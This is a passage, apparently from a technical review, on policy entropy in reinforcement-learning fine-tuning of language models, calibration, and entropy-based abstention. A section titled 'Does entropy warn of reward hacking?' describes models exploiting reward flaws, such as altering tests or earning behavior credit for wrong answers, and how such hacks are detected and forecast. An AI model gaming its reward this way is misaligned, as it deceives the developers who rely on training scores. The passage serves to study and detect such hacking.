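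Before reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning raised the model's single-attempt success rate from 15.1% to 18.7%. But it lowered the best pass@10 the model later reached (the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts) from 80.6% to 48.1%. Starting reinforcement learning from the highest-scoring checkpoint, as is common, would have meant using the one that led to the lowest pass@10.

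Aphale and Liu propose two checks. Before reinforcement learning, they flag a checkpoint if its average entropy is below 0.18 nats. They measure this from the prompt alone, at the point where the answer begins, so the figure isn't comparable with policy entropy averaged over whole responses. During reinforcement learning, they track the lowest entropy among five test problems and flag the run if it falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Stopping at step 150 saves 62.5% of the planned steps. In the table, the entropy figures come from one seed, while pass@10 is averaged over three seeds.

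| Passes through the data | Entropy before RL (nats) | Fall in entropy by step 150 | Checks that flag it | Best pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | neither | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | first | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | both | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | neither | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | both | 48.1% |

The checks flag the worst checkpoint but miss the second worst, at 3.8 passes. The first check also flags the checkpoint at 1.9 passes, which Aphale and Liu recommend because it did best in their larger final test, with a pass@10 of 64.3%. Their paper calls the first check a cautionary signal, but in their conference slides they tell developers to reject any checkpoint below the line, which would have ruled out the one they recommend.

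The paper chose its cutoffs to fit this one model and claims only that lower entropy before training goes with worse results after it. Across the 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed, the rank correlation was 0.69. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no such pattern. Its checkpoints averaged 0.185 to 0.399 nats, all above the cutoff, and all improved slightly with reinforcement learning. The lowest average was so close to the cutoff that, given the reported spread, at least one of that checkpoint's three seeds must have been below the cutoff, so the check would have raised at least one false alarm.

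The success rate explains the difference between the models more directly than entropy does. When it drops below 8.3%, more than half of groups of eight earn uniform rewards, which give GRPO no signal. The most heavily fine-tuned Qwen checkpoint fell to 2.0% by step 200, where about 85% of groups are uniform. DeepSeek's checkpoints started between 35% and 41%, well above that threshold. The 8.3% and 85% figures assume that all problems are equally hard. A mix of easy and hard problems with the same average success rate would produce even more uniform groups.

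Raising entropy did not repair the damaged checkpoint. Aphale and Liu tried label smoothing, a fine-tuning technique that moves a little of the target probability onto every token in the vocabulary, and the model's best pass@10 during reinforcement learning was 21.4%, the lowest in the study. A model can therefore pass an entropy check by giving more probability to useless tokens.

### Separating successes from failures

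Policy entropy averages over right and wrong responses, so it can't show which of them became less varied. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split sequence entropy by outcome. A program decides from the response $Y$ whether the reward $R$ is 1 or 0, so anyone who knows the response also knows the outcome. Uncertainty about the response therefore equals uncertainty about the outcome plus whatever uncertainty remains once the outcome is known:

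$$H(Y \mid x) = H(R \mid x) + p_+ H(Y \mid R=1, x) + p_- H(Y \mid R=0, x),$$

where $p_+$ is the chance of success and $p_-$ the chance of failure. The split is exact.

Suppose a model succeeds half the time, choosing evenly among four correct responses when it succeeds and among sixteen wrong ones when it fails. One training run raises the success rate to 90%, and the model still produces all twenty responses. Another leaves the success rate at 50% but narrows the model to one correct response and ten wrong ones. The table gives each term of the formula in nats, rounded.

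| Policy | Success rate | Outcome | Variety among successes | Variety among failures | Sequence entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| More accurate | 90% | 0.33 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 1.85 |
| Only narrower | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.84 |

Total entropy fell by almost the same amount in both runs, although one run fixed most of the model's errors and the other fixed none and lost three of its four solutions.

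The average token entropy in training logs splits more simply into the average for successes times $p_+$ plus the average for failures times $p_-$, with no term for the outcome. Yu and colleagues also divide the variety among valid successes into differences in strategy and differences in how the model carries out the same strategy. They track how much of the effective number of strategies, $e^H$, remains after training, where $H$ is the entropy over strategies.

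One study trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems with six objectives: GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, and two GRPO variants, EP-GRPO and GTPO. The objectives' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. On the 3B model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies but the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks (27.8%). On the 7B model, KL-Cov had the highest average accuracy (35.7%). GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training but still scored 61.0% (3B) and 71.0% (7B) on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, slightly below GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%.

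GTPO's low entropy hurt performance when the models could try a problem many times. GTPO kept the smallest share of correct strategies, 83.7% on the 3B model and 85.9% on the 7B. Models trained with it also solved the smallest share of MATH500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, 85.6% and 89.6%, while every other reported result was above 91%. A developer who tests only one answer per problem could miss this loss.

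Failed responses had higher average token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. Hard questions could explain this, since they produce both more failures and more uncertainty, so Yu and colleagues also compared successes and failures on the same questions, using 40 to 57 questions per model. Failures still had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in all but the two GTPO models, whose entropy had fallen nearly to zero. Training that removes most of a model's entropy may therefore also make entropy much less useful as a warning of errors, but two models trained with one objective aren't enough to establish this.

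The comparison on shared questions also excludes questions that a model nearly always gets wrong, because it required at least eight successes and eight failures per question. Those are the most dangerous cases, since a confident error is most likely there.

All these results come from one random seed and one small model family. The accuracy rankings are especially unreliable because some of the benchmarks have very few problems. One AIME problem changes the score on that test by 3.3 percentage points and the five-benchmark average by about 0.7 points. The finding about failed responses is more reliable because it recurred across objectives and at both model sizes.

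Yu and colleagues also tested the covariance formula for entropy changes. It gave the correct direction of change between neighboring checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, far better than the weak step-by-step correlations Jin and colleagues had found. But they used the logit changes between the two checkpoints as input, and those are known only once the later checkpoint exists. The result therefore supports the formula as an explanation of entropy changes, but engineers can't use the formula to forecast them.

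### A collapse visible in response length

In one of these runs, the 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered. The paper's results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The model's responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required box dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every response then failed, so most updates had no difference in reward to learn from. Clip-Cov's restrictions applied to few tokens and helped little.

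Yu and colleagues plot the entropy of this run but give no value for the period of the failure, which they diagnose from the other signals. The case therefore doesn't establish that an entropy alarm would have caught the problem in time. An alarm on response length or missing answers would have had a very large change to detect. They advise reading entropy together with reward variance, response length and whether responses finish properly.

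### Does entropy warn of reward hacking?

In reward hacking, a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. A programming model might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that any practical reward gives some very different behaviors the same score. A flawed checker may reward a valid proof and an invented argument equally.

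A hack and a real skill can produce the same entropy curve, because the advantages in the entropy formula come from the checker's rewards, whether or not the responses deserved them. Suppose a shortcut starts at 1% of responses and training raises it to 99%. The entropy of the choice to use it or not rises from 0.06 nats to 0.69 when half the responses use it, then falls back to 0.06. A correct new method that spread the same way would produce the same curve, so the low entropy at the end doesn't show whether the model has mastered a skill or settled on a hack.

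That conclusion comes from the mathematics, not from an experiment comparing entropy in hacked and honest runs. Verma's records of a hacked run don't include entropy. The reward in that run gave the search agent separate credit for correct answers and for behavior such as citing retrieved text, so the agent could earn points for its behavior even when its answer was wrong. Testing on held-out questions exposed the problem. Between steps 500 and 1,000, accuracy on those questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the training score rose to about 0.50. Verma then changed the reward so that good behavior earned credit only to the extent that the answer was correct.

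An alarm like the one in *Long-MDR* would not have triggered on Verma's training score, because that score was rising. Tai and colleagues reduce this risk by monitoring only the judge's score for the answer, without the bonuses and penalties for behavior. A model that learned to fool the judge would still not trigger the alarm.

When developers can recognize a hack, they can track it directly. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks with two known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses used a loophole. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner, because the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem also affected the timing.

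Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks how often a model's responses to each problem are correct, hacked or something else. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the typical onset of hacking in unseen training setups of a four-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each setup had an error of 23.5%, because onset varies a lot between repeated runs. The method depends on a detector that labels hacked responses, so it can't predict a hack that nobody has thought to look for.

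Entropy is more useful for detecting mode collapse than reward hacking. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that both can leave loss and reward curves looking healthy. Mode collapse calls for a measure of how varied the outputs are, while reward hacking calls for a judgment from outside the training loop, such as human ratings. Bajaj cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while its output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. A diversity measure can detect a change like that, but it can't show whether the rewarded behavior is the intended one.

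### Can a policy with no entropy adapt?

Policy entropy measures variation among responses to the *same* prompt, so a model can have low entropy and still adapt its answers to context. For example, a model that answers "yes" with probability 1 to half of its prompts and "no" with probability 1 to the other half has zero policy entropy, although its answers depend entirely on the prompt and could all be correct. Some people treat low entropy as a sign of rigidity, but an engineer can't infer from it that a model ignores context.

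Such a policy suits its present conditions but may be unable to relearn when they change. Suppose a model has a reliable method and an alternative that always fails, and training has cut the alternative to 0.1% of responses. Then the task changes so that the old method works half the time and the alternative always works, but the model almost never tries the alternative. Under the basic policy gradient with small steps, raising the alternative to 50% takes about 18 times as many updates from 0.1% as from 2%. Entropy at those two starting points is 0.008 and 0.098 nats, so a difference that looks trivial on a training plot can mean a long delay in relearning.

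An ideal learner could discover that conditions had changed without relying on random variation. It would notice that the old method was failing unexpectedly, work out which experiment would be most informative, and run it. Policy-gradient training, however, finds alternatives only by sampling them from a single policy. Low entropy is therefore a real warning about further training of this kind, but it does not show that the model responds badly to the prompts it receives now.

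## What alignment training does to uncertainty estimates

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning narrow the distribution whose entropy a deployed system uses to detect doubt. If training lowered every entropy value in proportion, answers would keep the same ranking and an engineer could lower the threshold to compensate. If training lowered entropy more on wrong answers than on right ones, their entropy values would overlap, and no threshold could separate them. Most studies find overconfidence after training. Whether training also worsens the ranking depends on the task, the training recipe and the kind of entropy.

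### Why base models start out calibrated

Pretraining minimizes the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the training text, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. So if a base model gives option B a probability of 70% on many multiple-choice questions, B should be right on about 70% of them.

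Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that the same pressure also calibrates a model's confidence in the meanings of whole answers. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning across a set of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from it would reduce the loss, and pretraining should already have made such a simple improvement. The argument holds only if the model can predict how its answers will divide among meanings before it writes the first token.

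To test this, the researchers sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and used the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised fine-tuned models were better calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, whereas DPO's optimum depends on what raters prefer, not on how often an answer is right.

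Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, because a model that hasn't worked through a problem yet can't predict its final answer. On grade-school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the usual early reference for this pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues cite it for the calibration of base models, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the loss of calibration under reinforcement learning. The newer measurements below come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't settle how well calibrated the leading closed models of 2026 are.

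### Overconfidence and ranking after reinforcement learning

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence, then averages the gap between each group's accuracy and its mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|,$$

where $n_m$ is the size of group $m$. If 100 answers with 90% confidence include 70 right ones, and 100 answers with 60% confidence include 60 right ones, the ECE is 0.10.

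*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave its own response. Training on mathematics raised average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and cut its variance from 0.006 to about 0.001. The table compares the model before and after GRPO, with separate training runs for mathematics and programming. "Overconfidence" is calibration error computed only over groups whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. The mathematics row gives plain means of five benchmarks, and two of these means differ slightly from the averages printed in the paper.

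| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.776 → 0.749 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8% → 32.0% | 0.482 → 0.393 | 0.478 → 0.522 | 0.634 → 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6% → 27.8% | 0.458 → 0.386 | 0.397 → 0.411 | 0.659 → 0.788 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.2% → 94.4% | 0.077 → 0.083 | 0.068 → 0.083 | 0.802 → 0.821 |

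Overconfidence grew in every row, but ECE fell in three of them because the model got more answers right. AUROC fell in mathematics but rose on all three programming tests, so a model can become more overconfident while its confidence better separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

This complicates the finding by Jin and colleagues that GRPO narrowed the gap in log-probability between right and wrong responses, and narrowed it most where entropy collapsed most. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking, since halving every log-probability would halve the gap but leave the AUROC unchanged. Jin and colleagues also measured entropy over the prompt tokens and found that it correlated only weakly with response accuracy, so it gives little warning of a wrong answer before the model starts to respond.

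An uncertainty estimate also depends on which part of the response is measured. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards and averaged the probabilities of the tokens in its final answer. This score had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. For a model trained on mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.52 on mathematics problems, which is close to guessing. They explain that the probabilities are high because the model has usually committed to an answer during its reasoning, before it writes the final answer.

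Reinforcement learning may do little further harm to semantic entropy as an uncertainty estimate in a model that has already been instruction-tuned. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three such models with right-or-wrong rewards. For each model, the average AUROC of semantic entropy over four question sets changed by no more than 0.02.

### When every sample gives the same answer

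Semantic entropy cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones when all the sampled answers share one meaning, because it is zero in both cases. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens with the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B on 790 TruthfulQA questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped answers whose wording overlapped enough. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

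On those questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 by definition, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Token entropy, averaged over the model's single most likely answer, scored 0.603. On the other 60% of questions the two were nearly equal, at 0.587 for token entropy and 0.572 for semantic entropy. Token entropy also took less compute, since it needs one answer instead of eleven, but it was still a weak signal.

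Liu then repeated the count on the first 200 questions with several other models, including two lineages that publish their intermediate stages.

| Model | Questions with one group | Average groups in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |
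| Zephyr, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The two Qwen models ran at the same numerical precision, so post-training probably caused the difference between them. But the base model's variety isn't necessarily useful, because nearly every question produces nine or ten groups and so looks about as uncertain as the others.

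Liu's claim that DPO causes the collapse rests on weak evidence. In the Zephyr lineage, the rate rose from 1.5% to 4.0%, which is only from three questions to eight, and supervised fine-tuning removed about as many groups on average as DPO did. In the Tulu 3 lineage, only one question collapsed, and average variety rose after the preference and reinforcement stages. Severe homogenization therefore depends on the training recipe, and developers have to measure it for each model.

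Liu also proposes that token entropy survives because preference tuning suppresses differences between answers more than hesitation within one answer. The study's figures for Zephyr show the reverse. Token entropy fell 34%, from 1.175 nats in the base model to 0.776 in the DPO model, while average semantic entropy fell 13%, from 2.170 to 1.897. The explanation may still hold for Qwen3-14B, which lost much more variety.

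### How firm are these numbers?

The 40% figure depends heavily on how one decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Grouping answers by sentence embeddings raised it to 79%. On the 200-question subset, wording overlap gave 28.5%, while classifiers that test whether two answers imply each other gave 6% to 9%. These classifiers are the closest to the original method of Kuhn and colleagues, but they tend to separate answers that agree on the main point and add different details, so their figures are probably too low.

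Semantic entropy built on those classifiers still had an AUROC of only 0.501 to 0.512. Homogenization can't be the main reason, since fewer than one question in ten had all its samples in a single group. The main reason could be bad grouping, or the misconceptions that TruthfulQA is designed to elicit, which a model may repeat in most of its ten samples but not all.

The results also depend on answer length, which the main experiment capped at 40 tokens. When Liu raised the limit to 200 tokens on 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 32% to 8%. In a separate test with 200-token answers from Mistral-7B, classifier-based semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.639.

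The labels behind the AUROC figures are also unreliable. A Llama model with three billion parameters judged which answers were right, and it agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers 77.1% of the time (a kappa of 0.487, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Counting groups needs no labels, so the collapse doesn't depend on the judge. The study has a single author, and every model in it is small and open.

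In 12 of the 24 TruthfulQA categories tested, wrong answers tended to have lower token entropy than right ones. The AUROC was 0.395 in those categories and 0.658 in the other 12. Liu takes this as evidence that the model is confidently wrong on some topics. But the categories averaged only 14 questions each, and an uninformative score would have an AUROC below 0.5 in about half of them by chance. It is less doubtful that token entropy is a poor guide to errors on these questions overall, with an AUROC of 0.520 in one of the study's experiments and 0.599 in another.

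### Token entropy on mathematics, and a cascade

Entropy was a better signal of errors on 500 GSM8K problems. Qwen3-14B got 84.4% right, and its wrong answers had 49% higher average entropy than its right ones. The highest token entropy in a response predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.724. When the system answered only the half of the problems with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose to 93.2%.

Solution length, an even simpler signal, did better. Wrong solutions tended to be longer, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.849 and raised accuracy to 96.0% at the same coverage. Adding entropy to length improved the AUROC by only 0.002. A stricter entropy cutoff didn't help either, since accuracy was 92.0% on the most confident 30% of problems. That is about 12 errors among the 150 most confident answers and only five among the next 100, so some wrong answers had the lowest entropy values.

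Because any one signal is weak, Liu uses a cascade of checks, ordered from least to most compute. Each check has two thresholds. The system flags a question that scores above the upper one, accepts a question that scores below the lower one, and passes everything in between to the next check. Token entropy comes first because it requires no extra compute. The second check uses embeddings to measure how close a question is to its nearest neighbors in a collection of other questions, on the theory that isolated questions concern unfamiliar topics.

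In a test on 401 TruthfulQA questions, the first check in the cascade settled 57.4% of them, so the second check ran only on the rest. The cascade's AUROC was 0.538, compared with 0.532 when both checks ran on every question. Both scores are near chance, so the saving is real but is little evidence about safety. A version with three checks reached 0.601, and abstaining on the less certain half of the questions raised accuracy from 55.1% to 61.0%. The most promising check compared answers with outside text and had an AUROC of 0.678 in the categories where token entropy failed, but that text was the benchmark's own list of correct answers, which a deployed system would not have.

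### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also ask the model how sure it is, but without special training its replies are often inaccurate. The model in Liu's study called 89.7% of its TruthfulQA answers true, when 41.9% were correct. Rewards based only on correctness provide no incentive for accurate confidence estimates, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer.

Damani and colleagues add a penalty for badly stated confidence, in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and receives

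$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in forecasting. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best confidence to state is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives 0.20.

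Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could receive a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The same problem returns if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would receive $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives general conditions under which a pair of rewards, one for right answers and one for wrong, encourages both accuracy and calibration. It also describes rewards that favor underconfidence or overconfidence, for developers who consider one mistake worse than the other.

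In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, RLCR cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 under ordinary rewards to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under ordinary rewards. On six question sets that the model had not trained on, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, a large improvement that still leaves a sizable error. The answer-token probabilities of the model trained with ordinary rewards ranked HotpotQA errors slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.72, although that model had not been trained to express this information. Those probabilities were still badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36.

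Ma and colleagues report that RLCR lowers accuracy, and they prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident and its confidence rises with correctness. On their five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 56.5% with RLCR and 60.4% with GRPO. Most of that difference may come from asking the model for a confidence score, because the GRPO model's average dropped to 57.4% when it also had to state one.

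The paper's method, DCPO, gives the reasoning and the stated confidence separate advantages, so the confidence reward updates only the confidence tokens. The target for the stated confidence combines the response's own correctness with the share of correct responses in its group. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with an ECE of 0.139 for RLCR.

Training a model to state calibrated confidence does not repair its entropy as an uncertainty estimate. Under the RLCR formula, the best policy always gives the answer most likely to be correct and states theVprobability that it is correct. If that probability is 60%, every sample would contain the same answer with a stated confidence of 0.6, so the confidence would be perfectly calibrated but the semantic entropy would be zero. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximizing average reward tends to leave much of a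 policy's probability on single outputs. Adding a confidence term to the reward doesn't change that. DCPO trains the reasoning and the answer exactly as GRPO does, so the usual pressure toward lower entropy remains.

### Training the answer distribution itself

Some methods do change the distribution from which a system computes entropy. Soft preference learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues that gives entropy its own weight, reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice tests. Yu, Niu and colleagues aim at semantic entropy directly. Their method, CSR, samples a group of responses as GRPO does and adds a second reward to the one for correctness. A correct response earns more the more it agrees with the others in its group, and a wrong response earns more the less it agrees:

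$$R_j = c_j + \lambda\left[c_j\,a_j + (1-c_j)(1-a_j)\right].$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $j$ is correct and 0 if not, $a_j$ is the share of the other responses that mean the same thing, and the weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and the other six all repeat one mistake. With $\lambda = 1$, each wrong response receives a reward of 0.29. If the six mistakes were all different, each would receive 1.00. Training therefore discourages wrong responses from repeating the same mistake, which is the kind of confident error that semantic entropy misses.

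The researchers trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested on HotpotQA and three other datasets. They converted semantic entropy (SE) into a confidence of $e^{-SE}$. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Model | AUROC at start | After ordinary RLVR | After CSR | ECE at start | After ordinary RLVR | After CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
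| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

CSR also improved most results under four other ways of estimating uncertainty from samples, so the improvement was not specific to one formula. Average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of ordinary RLVR. The gap was larger on HotpotQA itself, where Llama reached 27.0% with CSR and 30.8% without it.

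The reward's design may partly explain that drawback. In a group of eight responses, a wrong answer that no other response shares earns 1.2 once $\lambda$ reaches 1.2, while two correct responses earn 1.17 each. On hard questions, the reward then slightly favors a unique wrong answer over the correct one. When the researchers trained Llama with only the agreement term and no correctness reward, its accuracy fell to about 3%.

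Yu, Niu and colleagues also report that CSR beats RLCR, whose stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70 on the same models. That comparison favors CSR because the two methods were scored differently. For CSR, a question counted as right only if at least half of 16 samples were right, so a question with widely scattered answers was almost certain to count as wrong. RLCR was scored on a single answer. CSR's gains over the starting models and ordinary RLVR are more trustworthy, because all three were scored by the same rule. So far, those gains have been shown only for short factual answers, where another model can easily judge whether two responses agree.

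## Abstaining when entropy is high

Any model will get some answers wrong, and a deployed system can withhold some of these by declining to answer. An abstention system gives each question a risk score, such as semantic entropy, and answers only when the score is low enough. Its error rate depends on how well the score separates right from wrong among the low-scoring answers. Entropy often separates them badly because many right and wrong answers have an entropy of exactly zero.

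### Choosing a threshold

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold $\tau$ by running the model on calibration questions with known answers and marking each response right or wrong. They then take the largest $\tau$ that keeps the selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, at or below a target $\alpha$. The table shows an invented example with 200 calibration questions.

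| Answer if semantic entropy is at most | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.7 nats | 120 | 18 | 60% | 15% |
| 1.3 nats | 160 | 36 | 80% | 22.5% |
| no limit | 200 | 64 | 100% | 32% |

A target risk of 15% gives an entropy threshold of 0.7 nats. A target of 5% can't be met, because even the strictest threshold at which the model still answers anything leaves a risk of 10%.

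Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. With a useful score, the curve starts low and rises as the system answers more questions, while with a useless one it stays roughly flat at the overall error rate, here 32%. The area under the curve summarizes the score's performance over all thresholds, but it can hide poor performance at the strict thresholds a safety-critical system would use.

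The right target depends on how harmful a mistake is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a correct answer $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention zero, so the average score is coverage × (1 − risk − $t$). In the example, the best entropy threshold is 0.7 nats when $t = 0.7$, where one mistake cancels about two correct answers. At $t = 0.85$, one mistake cancels nearly six, and it is best to answer only when entropy is zero.

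### What conformal methods guarantee

An error rate measured on 200 questions is only an estimate of the rate in use. Conformal methods use a calibration set to provide a guarantee that holds for any model and any score, however poor. They assume that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. This assumption holds for random draws from one source, but may fail when the new question comes from a new group of users.

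One such method, conformal risk control, applies to any bounded loss that can only grow as the threshold loosens. For abstention, the loss can be 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. If the system would answer $k(\tau)$ of $n$ calibration questions wrongly at threshold $\tau$, the method takes the largest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{k(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

Adding 1 counts the new question as an error in advance. Since the new question is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ questions, the system then answers it wrongly with probability at most $\alpha$.

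In the example, a target of 10% allows the threshold of 0.7 nats, because 19/201 is 9.5%. But 15% of the *answered* questions were wrong at that threshold. The guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system refused, so a user who sees only the answers may find errors more often than the target suggests. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, needs a different guarantee because loosening the threshold can lower it as well as raise it.

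The guarantee is also an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so the error rate on one topic can be much higher. For this reason, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to groups of questions. A system can always satisfy the guarantee by refusing every question, and it has to do so when the target is strict and the score is poor. Phillips and colleagues also tune their thresholds on held-out questions but claim no conformal guarantee.

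### Computing semantic entropy in practice

Farquhar and colleagues' program groups ten sampled answers by meaning. It compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group and adds it to a group if the two answers imply each other in the context of the question. If the answer matches no group, the program starts a new one.

The method groups two answers together only if each implies the other. In one example, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

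Ten answers require between 9 and 45 comparisons, each in two directions, in addition to generating the answers. For longer texts, the researchers split a passage into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy on those questions. This requires even more computation.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wordings. Those experiments used models from 2023, but the method is still a common baseline. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false answers, implements it with the same grouping rule.

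Errors in grouping answers by meaning limit the accuracy of semantic entropy. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) analyzes a judge that recognizes some meanings better than others. With three possible meanings, under some conditions no method can reliably recover the true entropy from this judge's verdicts, even though it would be possible with a judge that is equally reliable on all three.

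### Estimating entropy from hidden states

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that sampling makes each answer take five to ten times as much computation. They instead predict whether semantic entropy is high with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing text. To train it, they computed semantic entropy from ten samples for each of many questions, labeled each question high or low, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the label from a single hidden state. This training requires samples from the model but not the correct answers.

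The probe can work on the last token of the prompt, so a system could refuse a question without generating an answer. Probes on the answer's hidden states distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and task. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had never been trained on questions with passages.

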